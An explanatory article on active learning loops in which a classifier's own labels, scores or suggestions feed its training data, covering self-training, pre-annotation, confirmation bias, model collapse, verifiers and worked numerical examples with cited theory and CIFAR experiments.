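# Active learning loops in which a model labels its own training data

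## How the loop works and where the model's own labels enter it

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds, with an algorithm choosing which unlabelled items people should label next. It is meant to save labour, since raw data is often plentiful but people's time is limited. A typical use is screening medical articles for a systematic review, which surveys all the research on one clinical question. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) describes how the algorithm selects articles, experts mark them as relevant or irrelevant, and each successive model is trained on more marked articles than the last.

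In the simplest form of active learning, people supply every label. Many systems save more labour by letting the model label part of the data itself, or by showing people the model's answer and asking them only to correct it. One model's output, including its mistakes, then shapes the next model's training data. Whether those mistakes fade or grow over the rounds depends a good deal on where in the loop the model's output enters.

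### Labels, classifiers and confidence scores

A label is the answer that goes with an item, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An item together with its label is a labelled example. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Most classifiers produce a number before they produce a category. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an output of 0.72 means an estimated 72% chance that an email is spam, and a person chooses the threshold above which an email counts as spam. A classifier's confidence score is the probability it gives to the category it picks. The same model produces both the answer and the score, so the score can be wrong too. Much of the trouble with self-labelling arises because a classifier can give a false answer a score as high as 0.99.

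### One round of the loop

In a hypothetical example, a company has 10,000 adverts and wants to find the ones that make false medical claims, the "positives". There are 500 of these (5%), but nobody at the company knows this yet.

Reviewers first label a random 200 adverts and find 10 positives. Engineers train a classifier on the 200 and run it over the other 9,800 to give each one a score between 0 and 1. The selection algorithm picks the 100 adverts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. Reviewers label those 100, and the engineers train a new classifier on all 300 labelled adverts. The next round then starts with 9,700 unlabelled adverts.

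*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, divides the loop into much the same steps and adds a rule for ending it. The loop stops when the labelling budget runs out or the model meets some condition, such as no longer changing. Projects also vary the batches as they go. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts on technology-facilitated gender-based violence, annotators labelled 954 items in Arabic, in successive batches of 50, 130, 217 and 557. The researchers chose the first batch for variety alone and the later ones for a mixture of variety and uncertainty.

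Picking the least certain items is usually called uncertainty sampling, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) traces to Lewis and Gale in 1994. There are three common versions. Least-confidence sampling ranks items by how far the top category's probability falls short of 1, margin sampling by the gap between the top two probabilities, and entropy sampling by how evenly the probability is spread over all the categories. With two categories, all three rank items identically, but with more, their rankings can differ. Suppose a three-way classifier gives one advert the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin sampling picks the first advert because its gap is 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the second. The other two methods pick the second, which has the lower top probability and the higher entropy (1.54 bits against 1.07).

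### Three routes into the training data

A model can influence its own training data in three ways. Engineers train on its labels directly, people see its labels before giving their own, or engineers use its scores to choose which items people label. A single gap in the advert data can illustrate all three. Suppose that 60 of the 500 false claims are customer testimonials for herbal remedies. A random draw of 200 adverts has about a 30% chance of including none of the 60. If that happens, the classifier has no example of the type and may well score all 60 around 0.03, which means it is 97% confident in the wrong answer.

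**Training on the model's labels.** Here the engineers set a cut-off, say 0.95, and add every advert with a higher confidence score to the training set under the classifier's own label. Such a label is a pseudo-label, and the procedure is self-training. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, explain why the system accepts only some of its labels in each round: if it accepted all of them at once, the retrained classifier would perform just like the old one. The choice of cut-off is awkward. A low one lets in more wrong labels, while a very high one puts great trust in a confidence measure that a small labelled sample may have biased. The new classifier then minimises a sum of three terms:

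average loss on human-labelled examples + γ × average loss on pseudo-labelled examples + a penalty on complex classifiers

Loss measures how far a prediction is from its label, and the weight γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The second term treats true and false pseudo-labels the same, so the classifier lowers its loss equally by matching either. In the advert case, the 60 testimonials enter the training set as negatives, alongside 10 positives from the first 200 adverts and any the reviewers found in the next 100.

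Many labelling tools fill in the model's label before the annotator opens the item, a practice known as pre-annotation. Wang, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)*, describe a system at Meta that can show annotators a suggested label with a confidence score and an explanation. They also warn that annotators may rely too heavily on the model's answers, so that the next model misses the human judgement it was supposed to learn from. For example, a reviewer who opens a herbal testimonial already marked "negative, 97%" may simply accept that label.

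Human labels in these loops need to be separated into two kinds, blind and verified. A person gives a blind label without seeing any model suggestion. A verified label is a model's label that a person has seen and then accepted or corrected. Once both are in a dataset as "human labels", nobody can tell them apart unless the system has kept a record. When annotators write text with a model's help, Wang and colleagues' system keeps such a record by saving both the model's draft and the person's revision. The system can also use a model to grade people's annotations. Those with low grades go back to the annotator and stay out of the training data, so the model can affect which human labels are used even after people have written them.

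**Choosing what people label.** The model can distort the data even when people label every item correctly without seeing its labels, because its scores determine which items they review. The testimonials score near 0, so uncertainty sampling, which picks items with middling scores, leaves them in the pool. The training set then lacks the examples that would expose the error. Having people label some random items partly solves this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which covers research where a language model does most of the annotation, includes a method that selects items for human labelling by their predicted error but mixes in 10% at random. Rare types still turn up slowly at that rate. With 10 random adverts in each batch of 100, the company would come across a testimonial about once in sixteen rounds.

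Systems often combine the routes. *Not All Labels Are Equal* (Elezi, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes one for object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a photograph. The system sends difficult images to people and pseudo-labels objects when the detector's confidence is at least 0.99. In one example, the detector makes a confident but wrong prediction for a potted plant, a class on which it does badly. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would skip the image, and ordinary pseudo-labelling would add the false label. To address this, the system also runs the detector on a mirror image of each photograph and gives priority for human labelling to images where the two predictions conflict.

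Elezi and colleagues also give a reason for keeping the pseudo-labels. If a loop collects only hard images, its training set stops resembling the data the model will work on. Adding easy images that the model labels confidently brings the set closer to that data again, so the routes can offset each other's faults as well as compound them.

| Design | Trains on a model's labels | People see the model's label first | Model chooses what people label |
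|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling with blind labels | no | no | yes |
| Self-training | yes | no | no |
| Co-training, where two classifiers label data for each other | yes, the other classifier's | no | no |
| Pre-annotation of random items | no | yes | no |
| Pre-annotation within active learning | no | yes | yes |
| Detector of Elezi and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Language model as annotator for a separate model | yes, the language model's | no, unless people check | in some versions |

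In Xia and colleagues' loop, a language model can replace the human labeller while a separate target model learns from the labels. If the language model stays fixed, its errors pass to the target but do not enter the language model's own training data. The target's scores may still influence which items are labelled, so a weaker form of feedback remains.

### Feedback, drift and two biases

Google defines a feedback loop as a situation in which a model's predictions influence the training data of the same model or another model. A feedback effect is therefore any change in a later model that results from an earlier model's output. The effect need not be harmful, since the later model may well be better if the pseudo-labels are mostly right.

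Drift occurs when what the model treats as a category moves away, over several rounds, from what people mean by it. In the advert example, "false medical claim" gradually comes to mean "false medical claim, except in a testimonial". Research on programs that extract facts from text uses a related term, "semantic drift". *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) uses it for the accumulation of labelling errors in such programs, including the paper's own web-reading system, NELL.

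Two biases can drive drift, and they are easy to confuse because both favour the model's existing answer. The first is in the model itself. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe how training on wrong predictions raises a network's confidence in them and makes it resist change. They call this confirmation bias, a term from human psychology, though no person needs to be involved.

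Anchoring, by contrast, is the human checker's tendency to stay close to the label the model suggested. It can occur even if nobody retrains the model. Automation bias is a broader, related tendency, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a human decision maker favouring an automated system's recommendation even when the system makes errors.

Engineers can counter confirmation bias by giving human labels more weight in training, but this does little good if reviewers have just copied the model's suggestions. In a loop with pre-annotation, confirmation bias and reviewers' tendency to accept suggestions may also reinforce each other. If a reviewer accepts a wrong label, the next classifier trains on it as a human judgement, and the next reviewer may then see the same wrong suggestion with a higher score.

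### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

A loop needs some measure of how far two labellers agree, whether they are a model and a person, two people or two successive models. The plain percentage misleads when one category is rare. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random, keeping their own proportions of positives and negatives. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean the labellers agree less often than they would by chance.

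A classifier that labels all 10,000 adverts negative is useless, but if a careful reviewer labels 500 positive and 9,500 negative, the two agree on 95% of the adverts. Multiplying the two labellers' shares for each category and adding the results gives the chance agreement, which is 0.95 × 1 for negatives plus 0.05 × 0 for positives, or 0.95. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95), or 0.

If a better classifier finds 300 of the 500 positives and wrongly flags 200 other adverts, it agrees with the reviewer on 9,600 adverts, or 96%, a gain of one percentage point. Chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. Kappa shows the improvement much more clearly than the percentage does. But both measure only agreement, which can be high even when the labels are wrong. If two successive classifiers both label the 60 testimonials negative,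 they agree on all 60, and an anchored reviewer will agree with them.

### Origins of self-labelling

*Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) traces the use of unlabelled data for classification back to self-training work of 1965 to 1970. Amini and colleagues note that self-training is also called decision-directed learning. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a pattern detector that used its own output in place of a teacher, and showed that it does not converge to the best possible detector but performs almost as well in practical cases. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings. For "plant", he trained a classifier on 188 uses that occurred near "life" or "manufacturing", added its confident labels to the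 training data, and repeated the process over a set of 7,538 uses. An example lost its label if its probability later fell below the threshold, so the method could undo early mistakes. Average accuracy over twelve words reached 95.5%, against 96.1% for supervised training. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used two classifiers, one based on the words on a web page and the other on the words in links to it. Each classifier added its most confident labels to a shared training set. Starting from 12 labelled pages, this method cut the error in recognising university course pages from 11.1% to 5.0%. The term "pseudo-label" entered deep learning in 2013, when Lee, in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a neural network on the category with the highest predicted probability as if it were the true label. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024)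 credits him with the first use of the technique in deep learning for images.

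## Mathematical analysis: when self-labelling corrects errors and when it adds to them

Researchers have proved that self-labelling can make a classifier better or worse. A loop simple enough to work out by hand shows both outcomes and makes the assumptions behind the general results easier to see.

### A threshold trained on its own labels

Suppose every item is a single number. Negative items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at −1 and positive items follow one centred at +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier labels items above a threshold positive and the rest negative. In each round, the system labels all the items, then moves the threshold to the midpoint between the mean of the items it labelled positive and the mean of those it labelled negative. The starting threshold might come from a few human labels, but after that the system uses only its own.

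If the two groups are the same size, the best threshold is 0. If the threshold starts at 0.5, the items above it have a mean of 1.46 and those below it a mean of −0.89, so it moves to 0.28. Each later round closes a little over 40% of the remaining gap to 0. In the next case, 95% of the items are negative and everything else stays the same.

| Round | Threshold, equal groups | Items mislabelled | Threshold, 95/5 split | Items mislabelled |
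|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 18.8% | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 16.8% | 0.01 | 15.7% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 16.2% | −0.29 | 23.1% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 16.0% | −0.48 | 28.9% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 15.9% | −0.60 | 33.0% |
| Limit | 0 | 15.9% | −0.83 | 41.2% |

When the threshold is 0.5, only 6.7% of the negative group lies above it. But that group is nineteen times the size of the positive group, so these negatives make up 6.3% of all items, compared with 3.5% for the true positives above the threshold. They lower the mean of the items labelled positive, which lowers the threshold, so more negatives are labelled positive. The threshold stops moving at −0.83, when 43% of the negative group is labelled positive and only about one in ten items labelled positive is correct.

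Starting from a better threshold does not help. The threshold with the fewest mistakes, about 1.47, mislabels 4% of items, but one round moves it to 0.53 and later rounds move it to −0.83 as before. The midpoint rule does not account for how many items each group has. This does no harm when the groups are equal in size, because the mistakes on the two sides balance when the threshold reaches 0.

Meanwhile, the labels fit better by the system's own measure, the average squared distance between an item and the mean of its assigned group, which falls from 0.74 to 0.45. The true labels would score 1.00, so the final labels fit better than the true ones by this measure. Successive classifiers also agree increasingly, since the threshold moves less each time.

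### Confidence as a training target

The threshold loop is an extreme case because it accepts every label it produces. But keeping only the confident labels also rests on an assumption about the data. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, made the assumption explicit. They trained a classifier to maximise

fit to the human labels − λ × entropy of the predictions on unlabelled items

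Entropy, which entropy sampling also uses to rank items, falls as predictions become more decisive. The weight λ sets how much decisiveness counts, and λ = 1 corresponds to self-training. Like the loss on pseudo-labels, the entropy term does not depend on the true label. If the score of a herbal testimonial falls from 0.03 to 0.005, its entropy drops from 0.19 to 0.05 bits and the training objective improves, even though the testimonial is a positive.

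A classifier can also lower its entropy by moving its boundary from crowded regions into sparse ones. This helps if the true boundary lies in a sparse region. Grandvalet and Bengio note that unlabelled data cannot help in general without an assumption like this, and that such data carry less information the more the classes overlap. In the threshold example, the groups overlap so heavily that density does not dip between them, whether the split is equal or 95/5.

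Grandvalet and Bengio tested both a favourable and an unfavourable case. In the favourable case, with two bell-shaped classes in 50 dimensions, average error across 75 set-ups was 14.1% with the entropy term, 14.9% without unlabelled data, and 10.4% for a classifier given every true label. They then redrew the classes so that the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster. A rival method that modelled the clusters directly got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone, because they chose λ by testing on held-out human labels and ended up with a value close to zero. Testing against a small set of true labels can therefore protect a loop by revealing that its pseudo-labels deserve little weight.

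### Conditions under which errors shrink

A classifier can improve on its own pseudo-labels if wrongly labelled items have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this idea into a theorem. Two items are neighbours if small changes, such as shifting or recolouring a photograph, can make them meet. The training objective combines fit to the pseudo-labels with a penalty for giving different answers to an item and its slightly altered versions. The guarantee needs three conditions:

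- Fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in any class are wrong.
- Any small enough set of items within a class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. This is the expansion condition, and the factor by which sets grow is the expansion factor.
- Few items can cross into another class through small changes. This is the separation condition, and μ is the share of items that break it.

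The new classifier's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is the expansion factor or, if smaller, 1 divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. With c = 6, pseudo-labels that are 10% wrong and μ = 0.5%, the limit is 5.2%, so retraining roughly halves the error. The penalty forces a wrongly labelled item and its neighbours to share an answer, and since most of the neighbours have correct labels, the correct answer fits the pseudo-labels better overall.

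The testimonials show how this can fail even when mistakes are fairly rare. They make up 12% of the positive adverts, well under a third. But if they resemble only one another, the expansion condition fails, because their neighbourhood is no larger than the group itself and contains no correctly labelled adverts to outweigh the error.

Separation fails in the threshold example. With the 95/5 split and a start at 0.5, 31% of the positive group has the wrong label. For that part to have a neighbourhood three times its size, neighbourhoods would have to extend about 1.9 units, nearly the whole distance between the two centres, and would include much of the other group. The example also lacks the penalty for inconsistent answers. From the fourth round on, more than a third of the negative group has the wrong label as well. Separation also fails when the groups are equal in size, but the threshold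 still reaches 0 because the groups are symmetric. The conditions Wei and colleagues give are therefore sufficient for success but not necessary.

Amini and colleagues describe a result in which self-training a two-class linear classifier converges to the correct answer, but only with a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled data.

### Gradual change and compounding error

Deployed systems often face data that changes between rounds. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a classifier that starts with labelled data and then retrains on its own labels as the data shifts in small steps. They assume that at every step some linear classifier separates the classes well, with a margin (a clear gap) on either side of its boundary, that each step moves items by less than this margin, and that the share of positives stays constant.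 One step of self-training then multiplies the loss by at most

2 / (1 − size of the shift as a fraction of the margin)

apart from smaller terms for imperfect separation and limited data. If each shift is a fifth of the margin, the factor is 2.5. Their bound for a whole sequence, with unlimited data, allows an initial loss of 0.1% to reach 24% after five shifts. Such growth can really occur, as Kumar and colleagues showed by constructing a sequence of datasets in which the loss at least doubles every two shifts until it reaches a half. Without any shift, the loss can grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. Even then a single round can double it, so a system that left the original classifier alone would do better.

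Gradual retraining can still be much better than not retraining when the data does change. One experiment used images of handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. The original classifier got 32% of the most rotated digits right, retraining directly on those digits gave 33%, and retraining through the intermediate angles gave 88%. Accuracy was only 34% when the intermediate sets instead mixed upright digits with a growing share of fully rotated ones. Each of these sets was close to the next in overall composition, but none contained digits at the angles in between.

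The proof also depends on regularisation, which limits the size of the classifier's weights. Without it, a classifier can fit its own labels perfectly by keeping its old boundary and raising all its confidence scores, which leaves its errors unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues proved a stronger result for bell-shaped groups. Self-training recovers the best classifier after every shift if the classifier starts close enough to the best one, the shifts are small and unlabelled data is unlimited. This is consistent with the 95/5 example, where the threshold goes wrong by sliding, because the boundary in their proof can't slide. It always passes through the point midway between the groups and can only turn around it.

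### Items the learner never asks about

Errors can also persist when the model only chooses which items people label. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with four groups on a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data from left to right. The classifier is again a threshold. The first group is negative and the last is positive. The second is positive, although it lies on the negative side, and the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half.

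Most of the data is at the two ends, so a random sample of ten items has a 35% chance of coming entirely from there. If it does, the threshold starts in the third group, roughly in the middle of the line, and the learner queries the item nearest the threshold. Every item it queries is also in the third group. The threshold settles at the middle of that group and misclassifies the whole second group, an error of 5%. A threshold to the left of the second group would have an error of only 2.5%, but the learner never queries the items needed to find it. Dasgupta and Hsu point out that even an unlimited number of correct labels would not help. Their own method groups similar items into clusters and queries random members of each cluster, moving on only when the sampled labels are nearly all the same.

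Some algorithms can safely label items themselves. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes one by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that keeps every classifier consistent with the labels so far. If all of them give a new item the same label, the algorithm adopts that label. Otherwise, a person labels the item. If one of the classifiers is perfect, every adopted label is correct, because the perfect classifier gives the same label. A later version handles data that no available classifier fits perfectly by keeping every classifier whose error is close to the lowest. An adopted label may then be wrong, but it adds the same amount to the error of every remaining classifier, so their ranking does not change.

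In the four-group example, this later algorithm initially keeps every threshold between the two ends as a candidate. These thresholds give the second group different labels, so the algorithm requests the true label. A confident pseudo-label lacks this protection because it comes from a single classifier, and others that fit the data equally well might assign a different label. The method can also greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For a threshold on perfectly separable data, Dasgupta calculates that about 20 well-chosen labels can give the same accuracy as a million random ones.

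### Reweighting labels that the model chose

Selection also distorts estimates of accuracy. Suppose a classifier is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 adverts and gets 30% of them wrong, while it gets 2% of the other 9,000 wrong. It makes 480 mistakes, an error rate of 4.8%. The company then has people label 200 adverts, each with an 80% chance of coming from the uncertain ones. On average, the sample contains 160 uncertain adverts, of which the classifier got 48 wrong, and 40 confident ones, of which it got 0.8 wrong. This suggests an error rate of 24.4%.

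Importance weighting corrects the estimate by giving each labelled item a weight:

weight = chance of picking the item in a purely random draw / chance of picking it in the actual draw

Each pick has a 0.8/1,000 chance of selecting a given uncertain advert, compared with 1/10,000 under uniform sampling, so that advert's weight is 0.125. A confident advert has a weight of 4.5. The weighted total is 48 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 9.6 mistakes, and dividing by 200 gives the true rate of 4.8%.

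These simple weights are only approximate when nobody labels an advert twice, because each pick changes the chances for the next. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived an exact correction. If N is the size of the pool, M the number of labels and q the chance of picking the item at step m, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

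For the first pick in the example, this gives a weight of 0.14 for an uncertain advert and 4.43 for a confident one. If selection is purely random, every weight is 1.

The correction requires every unlabelled item to have some chance of selection. A system that always picks the most uncertain items gives the testimonials no chance, so weighting cannot make up for their missing labels. The estimate then leaves out all 60 mistakes, or 0.6 percentage points of error. Farquhar and colleagues suggest sometimes picking items at random, or turning the selection scores into probabilities.

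Rare picks with large weights also make the estimate noisy. In the advert example, the estimate is 3.0% if no mistakes are found among the 40 confident adverts, 5.3% if one is found and 7.5% if two are. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford) therefore controls this variation as well as correcting the bias, and proves limits on how many labels its method needs.

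In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, reweighting improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse. Neural networks tend to look better on their training data than they are, while deliberately chosen hard items make them look worse. These errors partly cancel, and reweighting removes only the second. Farquhar and colleagues recommend reweighting for measuring a finished model, where this trade-off does not arise, but it assumes that the labels are right.

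### A fixed share of human labels

If people keep adding correct labels in every round, they can limit how far a loop moves. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, modelled a dataset that gains m human-labelled and k model-labelled items per round, with the model retraining on everything collected so far. They tracked a bias statistic, such as the share of photographs that a model labels as showing women. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's statistic can differ, on average, from that of its own training data. The gap between the model and the original human labels then never exceeds

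(m + k)/m × δ

however many rounds the loop runs. When half the new labels come from the model, the limit is 2δ, and when 80% do, it is 5δ. The new items must be random draws from an unchanging population, the human labels must follow the original pattern, and δ must not grow as the dataset does.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers that contain no clue to their job, where two thirds of the labels are "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A classifier that always picks the likelier label calls them all nurses, and retraining on those labels strengthens the bias. If it instead picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, the proportions stay the same, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "nurse".

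Their experiments mostly fitted this account. In one image set, half the images showed dogs. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. In a set of activity photographs, 70% of the people were women, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. This made the bound too loose to rule anything out. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female was 97%, or 95% when people supplied half the new labels. A language model that searched for the most likely wording exceeded the bound on one measure of repetition. The researchers attributed this to the model having no guarantee on δ.

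Even when drift is bounded, the system can mislabel many items. In the threshold example with the 95/5 split, suppose people correctly label a random 10% of the items in every round and the system labels the rest. The threshold then stops at −0.68 instead of −0.83, and 36% of items are still on the wrong side. If people label half the items, it stops at −0.35, with 25% on the wrong side. Even if people label every item, it stops at 0, with 16% on the wrong side, because the midpoint rule does not suit groups of such unequal size.

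### Keeping real data across rounds

A similar problem, called model collapse, arises in models that generate text or images. Successive models trained on earlier models' output lose quality and variety, and how much they lose depends heavily on whether the generated data replaces the original data or is added to it.

The effect of keeping the original data is easy to calculate for a model that estimates only the mean of a population. Each model makes its estimate from a batch of data, then generates a new batch of the same size centred on that estimate. If the next model is fitted only to the new batch, every round adds the same amount of sampling error, and after ten rounds the variance of the estimate is ten times that of the first. If each model is fitted to the original data and all the generated batches so far, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. The variance is then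 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original, which is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its name from this limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurred once generated data accumulated alongside real data.

The share of real data can therefore fall towards zero without the error growing indefinitely. *Position* (2025) argues that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation works for sufficiently well-behaved models but that others can still collapse badly.

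*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data does not generally solve the problem unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the accumulation results, which concern whether error grows without limit over the rounds, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* concerns whether a larger dataset can bring the error down to what real data alone would give. It also covers any generated data that differs systematically from the real distribution. Pseudo-labels that are consistently wrong about testimonials are closer to that case than to random sampling error, so accumulating old data is unlikely to be enough to correct them.

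### What a verifier has to get right

A verifier, which may be a person or another program, checks the model's labels and discards those it judges wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good it has to be. Let p be the share of the model's labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Retraining succeeds if p is below

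1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and fails if p is above it. This is the point at which half of the labels that survive are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can cope with a model that is wrong up to 75% of the time. One that keeps everything has a limit of 50%, the same as no verifier at all.

In the theorem, the new classifier matches the best possible one below the limit and gets everything backwards above it. The change is this sharp because the theorem assumes idealised conditions: unlimited data, two equally large classes, a linear classifier, and a verifier that treats both classes alike and judges each item independently. The 95/5 threshold example doesn't meet these conditions, and self-labelling fails there even though only 7.9% of the initial labels are wrong. Averages can also hide a failing subgroup. If the model mislabels every testimonial, any testimonials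 the verifier keeps will have false labels, however well the verifier does on other types.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a model that calculates eigenvalues, numbers that summarise a matrix. Its best guess was accurate to within 1% in about 20% of cases, but at least one of 50 candidate answers was that accurate in 60% of cases. The model could not use its own confidence to pick out the accurate candidates. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, while training on answers selected by a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. An imperfect verifier was also useful, because retraining began to beat the original once the verifier rejected about half of the wrong answers.

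A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues used Llama 3 to choose training examples from the output of a Llama 2 model. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the Llama 2 model, but its selections were only about as good as random ones, and Llama 2 did better when it selected from its own summaries. A verifier's usefulness depends on how well it separates right from wrong in the particular model's output, so its general accuracy is a poor guide.

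The results above concern a single round of retraining. Over many rounds, the verifier's errors matter more. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated retraining for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship. Filtering by an outside verifier improved the estimate at first, but the estimate eventually moved to the answer the verifier favours, which they call its "knowledge center". If that answer is wrong, the loop settles on the same error. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a related pattern in experiments that filtered generated data with a reward model, which scores answers. Performance rose and then fell when every round used the same amount of data. It generally kept rising when the amount grew over the rounds, although some runs declined after very long training.

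Yi and colleagues attribute the early gains to information the verifier brings from outside the loop. A reviewer who tends to accept the model's suggestions brings less of this information. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who kept 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, is swayed by the model's suggestions and starts keeping 80% of the wrong ones. The highest error rate the check can handle then falls from 75% to 53%, which is barely better than having no reviewer.

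## Experiments with classifiers trained on their own labels

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tested self-labelling mostly on image classifiers that are small by current standards. They used datasets with known labels but hid most of them from the classifier, so they could check its pseudo-labels against the true labels. This let them measure how a classifier becomes confident in its mistakes and compare ways of preventing that.

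### Measuring confirmation bias

A common test set was CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. In 2019 Arazo and colleagues gave a network the true labels of 500 training photographs and let it label the rest, updating its pseudo-labels after each pass through the data. The network fitted its own labels closely, so its training accuracy looked high, but it misclassified 52.4% of a separate set of validation photographs. A network trained only on the 500 labelled photographs had an error rate of 43.6%. Self-labelling probably did more harm than good here, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test photographs and the labelled-only network had extra protection against overfitting. With 4,000 true labels, self-labelling clearly helped. The error rate was 11.4%, compared with 19.3% for training on the labelled photographs alone.

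A network can be wrong without being confident, so a high error rate alone does not prove confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues therefore measured how certain the network was about the photographs it got wrong. For each one, they averaged −ln(p) over the ten classes, where p is the probability the network gives to a class. The result is 2.30 if the network spreads its probability evenly, 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each, and 6.22 if one class gets 99.1% and the others 0.1% each. This measure increased sharply during ordinary pseudo-labelling, so the network became more certain of its wrong answers.

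### When human labels run short

In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) studied the effect of using fewer human labels. They applied FlexMatch, one of the best self-labelling methods of the time, to "two moons", a toy dataset in which the points of each class form a crescent. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy also dropped steeply once the number of labels fell below a certain point.

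Wen and colleagues use the final accuracy of the pseudo-labels to measure confirmation bias. This is an imperfect measure, because a classifier with two labels per class also starts out worse. Their next experiment gives better evidence. They produced extra pseudo-labels by clustering the points and used them for five passes through the data, either at the start of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. These labels helped most at the start. In the earlier runs, the network also corrected few of its wrong labels after the first 25 of 200 training steps. Early mistakes therefore seem to cause most of the lasting harm.

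Wen and colleagues' method takes its first pseudo-labels from image features that a network has learned without labels. It combines these pseudo-labels with the classifier's predictions early in training and drops the feature-based labels later. On four image datasets, the method improved on the baseline by an average of 7%, and it could beat the baseline in about a third of the training time.

### Softer labels and more frequent human labels

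Soft pseudo-labels make it harder for a network to become overconfident because they keep all of its probabilities instead of only the top class. If the network gives a photograph 60% for cat and 40% for dog, those numbers become the label, so training does not treat an uncertain prediction as certain. Arazo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than hard ones, but Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, found no significant difference in their smaller experiments.

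Mixup goes further by blending pairs of photographs and their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% dog and 30% frog gets the label 70% dog and 30% frog. The network can then no longer lower its loss by assigning 100% probability to a single class for every image.

Arazo and colleagues also made the human labels appear more often. The network learns from a batch of 100 photographs at each step, and they put at least 16 human-labelled photographs in every batch. With 500 human-labelled photographs in the whole training set, a random batch would contain about one of them, and the network's own answers would supply the other labels. The table gives the validation errors, including those for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

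| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| With 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

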